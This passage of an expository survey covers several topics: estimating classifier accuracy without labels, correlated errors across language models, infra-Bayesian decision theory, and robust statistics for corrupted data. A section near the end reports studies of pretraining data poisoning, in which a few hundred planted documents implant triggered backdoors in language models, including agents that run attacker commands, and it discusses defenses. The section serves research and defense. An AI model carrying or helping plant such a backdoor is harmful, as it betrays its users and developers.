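For example, a designer might have three spam filters, one for each view. Half the mail is spam, each filter is as accurate on spam as on legitimate mail, and their errors are independent. The designer has no labelled emails but can count how often the filters agree. Filters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of emails, filters 1 and 3 on 66%, and filters 2 and 3 on 62%.

Two filters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so filters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree with probability

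p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If a₁₂ stands for twice the agreement rate minus 1, this simplifies to a₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The three pairs give a₁₂ = 0.48, a₁₃ = 0.32 and a₂₃ = 0.24, and therefore

(2p₁ − 1)² = a₁₂ × a₁₃ / a₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first filter is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. Agreement between pairs is enough here because balanced classes and symmetric errors leave only three unknowns. The square root could also be −0.8, since filters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often. The designer therefore has to assume the filters are better than chance, which is the same problem as naming the classes.

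λ matters when filters are weak. If filters 2 and 3 were each 55% accurate, they would agree on 50.5% of emails. With 10,000 emails, the standard error of an agreement rate is half a percentage point, so chance alone could bring the measured rate down to 50%, where the formula divides by zero.

More data fixes that problem, but not the errors caused by dependence between the filters. Suppose filters 1 and 2 are copies of each other with 80% accuracy, and filter 3 is independent of them and 70% accurate. The copies always agree, so a₁₂ = 1, and they agree with filter 3 equally often, so a₁₃ = a₂₃. The formula then gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 1, so it estimates an accuracy of 100% for both copies and 62% for filter 3.

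A weaker connection also makes the estimates wrong. If three filters were each 80% accurate and independent, any two would agree on 68% of emails. If two of them agree on 84% because they share some mistakes, while the third stays independent, the formula estimates that those two are 91% accurate, which understates their error rate by more than half. A million more unlabelled emails would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

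The designer can test for some of these problems by adding a fourth filter. Independence requires that a₁₂a₃₄, a₁₃a₂₄ and a₁₄a₂₃ all be equal, and a pair of copies among four otherwise independent filters breaks this rule. But suppose every filter actually detects whether an email looks like advertising, which matches whether it is spam 90% of the time. If each filter does this with 90% accuracy and the filters' errors in detecting advertising are independent, the formula gives 90% for each filter and the filters pass the test. Their accuracy on spam is only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

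Steinhardt and Liang partly relax the assumption by allowing the views to be independent given a finer category than the label, such as one of several ways to write the digit 4. But each category must still determine the label, and looking like advertising doesn't determine whether an email is spam.

### An experiment that met the assumption

Steinhardt and Liang tested their method on a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make each image, they picked a digit, drew three random images of it, and took every third pixel from each. The three sets of pixels came from different images, so they were independent given the digit. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and then changed the brightness of each pixel in the test images by an amount that depended on its distance from the centre. Using 10,000 unlabelled test images, the method accurately estimated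 the model's risk across the range of distortion.

The same equations can also be used to train a model, by choosing the parameters with the lowest estimated risk. This requires a seed model that already matches the class names correctly on average, and it typically takes far more data than estimating risk, by a factor of about the number of parameters. When the distortion was small, the new model did worse than the unadapted seed model. As the distortion grew, the new model's performance fell much less and stayed close to that of a model trained on labelled images from the test distribution. With a seed model trained on only 300 labelled images, results were generally good but more variable. The tensor decomposition sometimes gave the algorithm a bad starting point, in which case the researchers retrained the seed model differently.

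The experiment shows that the algorithm can solve the equations at a realistic sample size, even when the test images look very different from the training images. It provides no evidence that real data satisfy the equations, because the researchers built the independence into the data. In an ordinary photograph of a digit, taking every third pixel puts neighbouring pixels in different sets, so one thick pen stroke darkens pixels in all three. Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. Five years later, in the discussion under Shlegeris's post, Steinhardt was harsher, writing that the statistical assumptions were "not really reasonable" and that the method was therefore "way too brittle in practice".

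### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Large language models often give the same wrong answers, so putting a question to dozens of them yields fewer independent views than their number suggests, even though many companies train them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

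Two models can agree more often than chance even if their answers are independent given the label, for example if both tend to guess option C. But to reach 60% agreement this way, both would have to put about three-quarters of their wrong answers on the same option. A more likely explanation is that some wrong answers are tempting and some questions are hard for everyone.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of all questions). Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. In the three-filter formula, these models would count as almost exact copies, but a designer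 who went by their names would have taken them for separate views.

These shared errors also distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the answer key, a common method when there are no labels. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and gives the same wrong answer as any other model on 60% of the questions that both miss. A model that is right on 60 questions, all among the judge's 80, gets credit for 12 shared mistakes and scores 72. A model that is right on 90, including the judge's 80, scores only 86. Kim and colleagues found in their data that judges overrated weaker models, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. They recommend using some true labels to correct the scores for each pair of judge and model.

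Newer evidence also supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote of 15 independent filters, each 80% accurate, would be right 99.6% of the time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model is more likely to adopt another source's error when it is already inclined to make the same error, so a second model is a poor check on the mistakes it shares with the first.

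Checking a few hundred randomly chosen cases by hand is safer than label-free estimation when people can label them, because the precision of a random sample doesn't depend on how the filters' mistakes are related. The value of label-free estimation therefore depends on how well it works when nobody can supply those labels.

### Settling for a range

The designer can also weaken the independence assumption and accept a less precise answer. A risk is partially identified if the data and the assumptions confine it to a range without determining its value. A cautious designer then uses the top of the range, which is the worst-case risk over all environments consistent with the data and the assumptions. Steinhardt and Liang left open whether two independent views are enough for an upper bound on risk, and how much dependence their method could tolerate. Both questions have simple answers in the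 example with balanced classes and symmetric errors.

Suppose the designer has only filters 1 and 2, which are independent, better than chance, and agree on 74% of emails. Then (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 0.48. The second factor can't exceed 1, so the first is at least 0.48. Filter 1 is therefore between 74% and 100% accurate, and its worst-case error is 26%.

With all three filters, the designer could allow each pair to agree up to 2.5 percentage points more or less often than independent filters of the same accuracy would. This changes each a by up to 0.05, and the worst combination gives

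(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.43 × 0.27 / 0.29 ≈ 0.40

The guaranteed accuracy of filter 1 falls from 90% to 82%. With an allowance of 5 points, the guarantee falls to 75%. With no limit on dependence, we can infer little about accuracy from agreement, because two filters can agree and both be wrong. But at least one filter errs on each of the 26% of emails where they differ, so their error rates must still add up to at least 26%.

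This range represents the uncertainty better than the single figure of 90%, but its accuracy depends on the allowance, and unlabelled data can't fully justify any particular choice of allowance. A designer might measure the dependence between older models on questions with known answers. But if more accurate models share more errors, as Kim and colleagues found, that measurement would tend to be too low for newer models.

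### Infra-Bayesianism

Agents that act and learn can also use a form of partial specification. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses that each give exact probabilities for everything it might observe, and it becomes more confident in those that predict well. If the truth isn't on the list, the agent can become confident in a false hypothesis.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why an agent's hypothesis class often doesn't contain the truth when agents face each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing a game, and each assumes the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. If Bob uses a strategy outside H, Alice's assumption is false, and the same goes for Bob's assumption if Alice does.

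Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents in this position, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy set out its foundations in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Each hypothesis describes only some properties of the environment, so it corresponds to a set of environments instead of one. The agent picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set.

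Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits and can bet on each, winning or losing 1. It hypothesizes that bits in odd positions are 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the past, while bits in even positions are arbitrary. Betting on 1 in an odd position gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in expectation in every environment that fits this hypothesis. For any bet on an even position, some environment that fits the hypothesis makes the bet lose. The agent therefore bets on 1 in every odd position and declines the other bets, which guarantees an expected gain of 40 over 100 bits.

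The theory requires the set to be convex, which means that if two probability distributions belong to it, so does every mixture of them. Including the mixtures doesn't make the adversary stronger, because the expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under the two distributions.

In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Daniel Filan asks what the agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. Kosoy first replies that it is unclear what such an average would be in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Averaging can also cause practical problems, as in the example of the bits. An agent that treats the even bits as fair coin tosses would accept a bet that wins 1.1 or loses 1, because its average value is 0.05. If an opponent chooses those bits, the agent can lose every time.

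The agent could also consider a more specific hypothesis, under which the even bits are 1 with probability 0.7. If that hypothesis is true, betting on every bit earns an average of 0.6 per bit, compared with 0.4 for betting only on the odd bits. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, observe that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So it can't decline good bets on the even bits forever, and has to try some and stop if they go badly.

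### What the agent would have earned

New evidence causes a difficulty that doesn't arise in ordinary probability. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate it with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

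Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right. The table shows the expected rewards of the two plans that do so, before the coin lands:

| What the agent says after heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what it can still earn. Saying "heads" earns 1 or 0 and saying "tails" earns 0 or 1, depending on the environment. The two answers look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

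Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording the expected reward from the possibility that didn't happen, which here is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Heads had a probability of one half, so the agent adds those amounts to half of what it can still earn. This gives the same values as the table, and the agent again says "tails". Each member of the set therefore has two parts, a weighted probability distribution over what can still happen and a number for the expected reward from what didn't.

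### How fast can such an agent learn?

The regret bounds concern bandit problems, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines. In each round the learner picks an option, called an arm, and sees only what that arm produces. In the version from Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a hypothesis gives a convex set of outcome distributions for each arm, and the adversary picks any distribution from the set in every round. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret over T rounds is

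T × V* − the learner's expected total reward

where V* is the best worst-case reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis. This is an easier standard than the best policy in hindsight, which would require exponentially many episodes in problems like the combination lock.

For hypotheses that consist of linear equations, Kosoy obtained regret of order √T in 2024. Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension of the class from its square to the dimension itself. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, where the adversary can choose among the possible transitions, they obtain regret of about

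H × √(S³ × A × T)

over T episodes. They didn't provide an efficient algorithm for either problem.

Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case of the linear problem. A hypothesis in this case might fix how the average total of two outcomes depends on the arm, while leaving the split between them to the adversary. Their learner works roughly as follows:

1. Keep a region of average outcomes that experience so far suggests are possible for each arm.
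2. For each arm, add to the reward of every possible outcome an amount that grows with the outcome's distance from the region, so that distant outcomes count for less as the worst case. Choose the arm whose lowest total is highest.
3. Play that arm and track its average outcome. Once the average is convincingly outside the region, enlarge the region to include it and return to step 2.

The region starts small and leaves out many bad outcomes, so the learner is too optimistic at first. Each time the learner does worse than it expected, the region grows substantially, and the number of these enlargements grows only as the logarithm of T. The learner never discovers options that the adversary never uses, but those options don't hurt its performance.

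A simpler version that plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds has regret of order T^(2/3). Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduces this to √T. Over a million rounds, that lowers regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak report that an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, found this improvement.

Their algorithm requires the arms and the outcomes each to fill a ball (a disc in two dimensions, a solid sphere in three). The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes are instead shares that add up to 100%, or if the arms fill a general shape with flat sides. In either case, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't find the best arm in polynomial time unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is still hard.

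In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for small problems in which the state doesn't change. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in an environment where some probabilities were deliberately left unspecified. The experiment is a useful check that the theory can be implemented. But like the MNIST experiment, it tests the method where its assumption holds, and an agent that maximizes its worst-case outcome ought to do well on a worst-case measure.

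### What the agent still has to assume

The main argument for infra-Bayesianism is that a partial hypothesis is much easier to get right than a complete one. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects will move but not what people will do. The robot needs only a set of possibilities that contains the people's behaviour, not a model of them. But the guarantee still depends on some hypothesis being true. If the odd bits switch to being 1 only 30% of the time, each bet on them loses 0.4 on average, and the agent has no guarantee unless another of its hypotheses covers the change.

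Making the set larger protects against such errors but reduces what the agent can achieve. If the robot's set allows a person to step into its path at any moment, the plan with the best worst case may be to stand still. Defenders of the theory reply that the agent can also hold a hypothesis that people rarely do this, and learn to rely on it. That works if the hypothesis is true and the robot can test it without causing an irreversible accident.

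Small changes to the limits of the set can also affect the agent's decisions far more than they should. Suppose the agent can stake up to £100 at even odds that an even-numbered bit will be 1, and cares only about its expected winnings. If it thinks the probability lies between 51% and 70%, its worst-case expected gain is 2% of the stake, so it stakes the full £100. If the lower limit is 49%, it stakes nothing. An agent that averaged over either range with equal weights would bet in both cases, because the average probability is about 60%. With infra-Bayesianism, the designer doesn't have to choose those weights, but still has to choose the limits or find data from which the agent can learn them.

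## How does robust statistics learn from partly corrupted data?

In robust statistics, the designer applies partial specification to the training data. ERM treats the empirical distribution as the true one, whereas the robust statistician assumes only that the data come from a distribution within some distance ε of a well-behaved one, and looks for an estimate that is close to the truth in every case that fits this assumption. This doesn't require knowing which examples are bad, or whether a spammer, a typing error or a faulty sensor produced them.

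### What the adversary may do to the data

Suppose 10,000 people report how many minutes a day they spend deleting spam, and the designer wants the average. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the reports come from a mixture:

observed distribution = (1 − ε) × true distribution + ε × noise distribution

The adversary picks the noise distribution. If the noise fraction ε is 5%, about one report in 20 can take any value, but the adversary can't remove any of the honest reports.

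Total-variation corruption also lets the adversary remove honest data. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The adversary may pick any distribution within ε of the true one. If ε is 5% and 5% of people spend over an hour a day on spam, Huber's adversary can reduce their observed share only to 4.75%, while the total-variation adversary can reduce it to zero.

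*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) mostly uses a stronger model, in which the adversary reads all the reports and then replaces up to a share ε of them, here up to 500 reports of its choice. Under the malicious noise described earlier for classification, the examples the adversary can replace are selected at random.

The true distribution has to be well-behaved because otherwise a small corruption can erase the information the designer needs. Diakonikolas and Kane imagine a distribution that gives its own mean a probability of ε and every other single value a probability of zero. With uncorrupted data, the designer can find the mean by waiting for a value to appear twice. An adversary who can replace a share ε of the data can remove the repeats, and the remaining data may reveal nothing about the mean.

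### From one dimension to 10,000

A single false report of a million minutes raises the average of 10,000 reports by 100 minutes, and a larger number raises it further, without limit. The median is much safer. Let the honest values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Huber's adversary put its 5% far out to the right. The observed median is then the point m with half of all the data below it:

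0.95 × (share of honest values below m) = 0.5

Suppose 95% of the data come from a standard normal distribution and the other 5% are bad values far to the right. Half of all the data must lie below the median, so 52.6% of the good data must lie below it, which puts the median at about 0.066. Moving the bad values further out does not change the median. A total-variation adversary can also delete 5% from the left of the distribution, which moves the median to about 0.126.

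More data doesn't remove this error. Two bell curves whose means are 0.132 apart overlap so much that Huber's adversary can make the corrupted data from both follow exactly the same distribution. Any estimate is then at least 0.066 away from one of the two means, so no method has a better worst case than the median.

With many features, however, small errors add up. Suppose each example has 10,000 features, all independent and standard normal, and the designer takes the median of each one separately. The adversary gives its 5% of examples a huge value on every feature, so each median moves by 0.066. The distance between the estimate and the true mean is then

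0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6

An error of 6.6 is very large because uncorrupted examples have a standard deviation of only 1 along the line from the true mean to the estimate. The estimate therefore lies far beyond nearly all of them in that direction.

Throwing out extreme examples before averaging doesn't solve the problem. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every uncorrupted example is between 97 and 103 units from the mean. The adversary can put its examples 100 units away, all in one direction, so their distance doesn't distinguish them from uncorrupted examples. They then move the ordinary mean by 5% of 100, or 5 units.

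Statisticians have known since the twentieth century that better estimators exist. The Tukey median, for example, combines one-dimensional medians taken in every direction, and its error is of order ε regardless of the number of features. But computing it is NP-hard in general, and the known exact methods are infeasible well below 10,000 dimensions.

### Resilience

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) gives a simple condition under which a good estimate exists. A distribution is resilient if deleting any share ε of it moves its mean by at most some distance ρ. A distribution isn't resilient if a few huge values account for much of its mean, because deleting them would move the mean a long way.

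If two resilient distributions are within total-variation distance ε of each other, they share at least 1 − ε of their probability mass. Deleting from each the part that the other lacks leaves the same distribution in both cases. Its mean is within ρ of both original means, so those means are at most 2ρ apart.

This gives the designer a method, at least with unlimited data and computing time. The designer picks any resilient distribution within ε of the observed one and reports its mean. The true distribution is also within ε of the observed one, so it may be 2ε from the chosen one, and both must be resilient to deleting a share 2ε. For a standard normal distribution and 5% corruption, the worst deletion removes the top 10% in some direction, which moves the mean by about 0.195. The estimate is therefore within about 0.39 of the true mean, twice that shift, in any number of dimensions.

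In the finite version of the argument, the adversary adds 500 bad examples to 9,500 honest ones. The designer looks for any 9,500 examples that form a resilient set, without having to work out which examples are bad. This set may include all 500 bad examples, but it must share at least 9,000 examples with the honest set, so the means of the two sets are still close.

Resilience follows from weaker assumptions than a bell curve. Suppose only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, which statisticians call bounded covariance. If the deleted share ε lies on average a distance m from the mean in some direction, it contributes at least εm² to the variance there, so m is at most σ/√ε. Deleting it moves the mean of the rest by

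ε × m / (1 − ε) ≤ σ√ε / (1 − ε)

The method's error is therefore of order σ√ε. With 5% corruption, the argument above (which allows for deleting 10%) limits the error to about 0.7σ.

No method can improve on the √ε rate under this assumption. In one case, every honest value is 0, and the adversary adds values of 4.47σ that make up 5% of the data. In another, nothing is corrupted, but 5% of the honest values are 4.47σ and the rest are 0, which gives a variance just under σ² and a mean of 0.22σ. The data look the same in both cases, so any estimate is at least 0.11σ from one of the two honest means.

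Stronger assumptions about rare, extreme values give smaller error bounds. Steinhardt and colleagues show that if the k-th moments (averages of the k-th power of the distance from the mean) are bounded, the error is of order ε^(1 − 1/k). With 5% corruption, that expression is 0.11 for fourth moments, compared with 0.22 for second moments.

### Filtering

Searching for a resilient set directly is impractical because there are about 10^860 ways to choose 9,500 examples out of 10,000. In 2016 two groups found fast methods for estimating a mean in high dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues presented one of these methods, called filtering, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*.

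Filtering works because bad examples can move the mean far only if they pull in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. In the example with 10,000 features, the adversary put 5% of the examples 100 units out along one line, which raised the variance along that line from 1 to about 476. If the adversary had scattered them in random directions, they would have been very hard to find, but their effects on the mean would have mostly canceled out, so the designer could have left them in.

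Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the current examples and find the direction in which they have the largest variance.
2. If that variance is no higher than honest data could plausibly produce, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, score each example by the square of its distance from the mean along that direction. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring share ε, and set all others to zero.
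4. Remove each example with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Go back to step 1.

In the example, the bad points pull the mean 5 units towards themselves, so they are 95 units from it and score about 9,000, while most honest points score between 10 and 50. The first round removes all the bad points and no honest ones. A subtler adversary would put its points closer to the mean, where their scores would overlap with those of honest points, and the filter would remove some honest points too.

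The proof allows for the loss of some honest examples. When the variance is too high, the bad examples must account for at least half of the total score, because honest examples can't produce so much excess variance. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many bad examples as honest ones. Because the number of bad examples is limited, with probability at least two-thirds the fraction of honest data the algorithm removes is at most a small multiple of ε. The algorithm must also stop eventually, since each round removes at least the example with the highest score.

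When it stops, some bad examples may remain, but the variance is low in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the remaining bad examples then can't have moved the mean far. The error is of order σ√ε for data with bounded covariance, which matches the limit above, and ε√log(1/ε) for normal data. The table compares the methods for 5% corruption of normal data with 10,000 features, and its last two rows leave out unknown constants.

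| Method | Worst-case error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | Unlimited | Very short |
| Median of each feature | 6.6 (Huber's model) | Very short |
| Tukey median | Order of 0.05 | Impractical |
| Filtering | Order of 0.09 | Polynomial |

Filtering needs a lot of data. For normal data, the required number of examples is on the order of the number of features divided by ε², which is four million here. For data with bounded covariance, where the guarantee is weaker, it is closer to 200,000. The number of rounds seems to be less of a problem. Diakonikolas and Kane report that one randomized version typically needed only a few rounds on real data sets with planted bad examples.

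The method can also protect training. A model is usually trained by repeatedly adjusting θ in a direction computed by averaging over the examples, and a designer can replace that average with a robust estimate of the mean.

The designer still has to choose ε and a limit on the variance of the honest data, and either choice can be wrong. Suppose 3% of a spam filter's users write in a language that nobody else uses. Their emails differ from the rest in the same direction, so they raise the variance just as a group of planted examples would. If the designer's limit doesn't allow for them, the algorithm removes much of their mail from the training data, and the spam filter may work badly for these users.

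### The distance between a sample and its source

The argument for resilience compared whole distributions, but a designer only has a finite sample. If the true distribution is continuous, its total-variation distance from the sample's empirical distribution is 1, the largest possible value, even if the sample is very large and uncorrupted. This is because the empirical distribution gives a probability of 1 to the event that a new value exactly equals one already in the sample, while the continuous distribution gives it a probability of 0.

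The designer therefore can't look for a continuous, well-behaved distribution within ε of the data, because every such distribution is at distance 1 from the data. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, solve this with a weaker distance, which considers fewer events. For estimating a mean, they compare only the probabilities that a weighted sum of the features exceeds some threshold. The distance is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities over all choices of weights and threshold.

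These are the events a linear spam filter can pick out. With d features, their VC dimension is about d, so the gap between a distribution and an uncorrupted sample of size n shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). For 10,000 features and four million examples, √(d/n) is 0.05, equal to ε.

Zhu and colleagues show that if two resilient distributions are close under a weaker distance, their means are also close, which might not be true of distributions in general. They project both distributions onto the direction in which the means differ most, then cut off the top ε of the distribution with the higher mean and the bottom ε of the other. Because the shares of the two distributions above any threshold differ by at most ε, the first distribution's mean is now no higher than the second's. By resilience, each cut moved a mean by at most ρ, so the original means were at most 2ρ apart, as before.

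Zhu and colleagues also consider an adversary who may change every value instead of replacing a few. They limit the average distance that the values move, known as the Wasserstein distance. An average move of 0.1 can't change the mean by more than 0.1, so the mean is easy to estimate. The spread is harder to estimate, because moving one value in a thousand by 100 units is also an average move of 0.1 but can add about 10 to the variance. Limiting the damage again requires resilience-type assumptions.

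### When half the data are bad

The guarantees get weaker as ε grows. When the adversary contributes 40% of the examples, Steinhardt and colleagues' argument requires honest data whose mean would change little whichever two-thirds of the honest examples were deleted. At 50%, the argument fails completely, as does every other method that returns a single answer.

Suppose the honest values are clustered around 0, and the adversary adds an equal number of values in an identical cluster around 1,000. The data would look the same if the honest values were around 1,000 and the adversary had added the cluster around 0. Any estimate is at least 500 away from the truth in one of these cases, and the adversary can make the error arbitrarily large by moving its cluster further out.

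The designer can still narrow the answer down to two candidates. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study this goal, called list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. A share α of the data is honest and the rest can be anything. The learner must return a short list of estimates, at least one of which is accurate.

A short list is enough because the adversary needs many examples to build a convincing decoy. If 10% of the data are honest, the adversary can build at most nine separate clusters of the same size as the honest one. It could build smaller clusters, but the learner can ignore any that are much smaller than the honest share. In the version by Steinhardt and colleagues, the learner covers the data with at most 2/α nearly separate resilient sets, or 20 when α is 10%. The honest examples must overlap substantially with at least one of these sets, and that set's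 mean is a good estimate.

Charikar and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm whose best estimate has an error of about σ/√α, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10% honest data, the error is about 3.2σ. This is small compared with the distance to the decoys, which may be thousands of σ away, though it would be a poor result if most of the data were honest.

To pick the right answer from the list, the designer needs information that the adversary can't imitate. Charikar and colleagues suggest using a few verified examples, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length. A company might be unable to check a million crowdsourced labels but could easily check 20. The designer also has to know that a reasonable share of the untrusted data is honest, since otherwise every estimate on the list could be wrong.

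### Is a fixed percentage the right limit for language models?

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could therefore plant documents that give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Under that assumption, an attacker must plant more documents as training collections grow.

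*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each combination three times with different random choices.

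The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and they considered a rise of 50 a successful attack. With 250 documents, the average rise was over 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't work reliably at any size with 100.

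The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, so the number of poisoned documents predicted its success much better than their share of the training text did.

The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. In one, the researchers continued pretraining an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they trained a finished model further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) so that it would obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that ordinary web users can't reach the data that developers use after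 pretraining, so attacks at this later stage need a different kind of access.

These results are consistent with the theorems of robust statistics, which limit the damage to an overall quantity such as a mean. At a contamination of 0.00016%, σ√ε is about 0.001σ, so the poisoned documents could hardly move the mean of anything with bounded variance. Even if they all lay 100 standard deviations out in one direction, they would raise the variance there by less than 2%. The filtering algorithm would therefore probably leave them in, which would be the right choice for estimating a mean.

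A backdoor depends on a much smaller part of the data, the documents that contain its trigger. If honest text almost never contains the trigger, the attacker wrote nearly all of these documents. The contamination fraction among them is then close to 100%, far too high for a learner to recover the truth from the examples alone. Adding a billion ordinary documents doesn't change this, because none of them shows what should follow the trigger. The model's average loss on honest text doesn't reveal the problem either.

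The share of bad data still matters for average performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the pretraining text and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, ε, with an exponent that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. They prove that if the training objective is smooth and the clean model is at its optimum, the damage should normally grow as ε², so halving the contamination cuts the damage by three-quarters. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, so they need another explanation.

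Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on a trade-off familiar from robust statistics. If rare, extreme examples carry useful information, limiting their influence loses some of that information, but letting them count fully also gives poisoned examples more influence. In a simplified model, the best compromise produces a fractional exponent. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

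It is less clear how often backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a finished product. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied between setups, but they didn't test realistic safety training. Two later studies point in different directions:

- In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted public comments shifted models' preferences between pairs of named entities. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 74% of the time, against 55% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, this model kept about 40% of the shift. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.
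- According to 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic found that larger models were more vulnerable. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. For 92.7% of the triggered prompts, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt would be lower, but the clean training had clearly not removed the backdoor.

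The two studies planted different behaviours and used different training afterwards, so the effect of size may depend on either difference. Both also used fixed percentages of poisoned data, and 0.1% is more than 600 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter models. The studies therefore don't show whether a few hundred documents could produce a lasting backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

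Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model, and adapt. This advantage depends on what the defender looks for. A developer who trusts a collection because no outsider could have written 0.1% of it would miss an attack of the size that Souly and colleagues tested. Limiting how many documents one source can contribute is a better defense against such an attack, provided the developer can tell which documents come from the same source.

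## What does worst-case protection cost compared with fitting the data at hand?

A designer who trains for the worst case usually gives up some accuracy on ordinary data, and may need more examples and more computing time. These sacrifices bring no benefit if the harm comes from something the designer did not protect against. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the natural baseline because it uses only the data at hand and minimizes the average loss on it.

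Suppose 90% of a company's mail comes from regular contacts and 10% from strangers. ERM produces filter A, and a worst-case method produces filter B. The error rates are invented:

| Filter | Regular contacts | Strangers | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 40% |
| B | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 12% |

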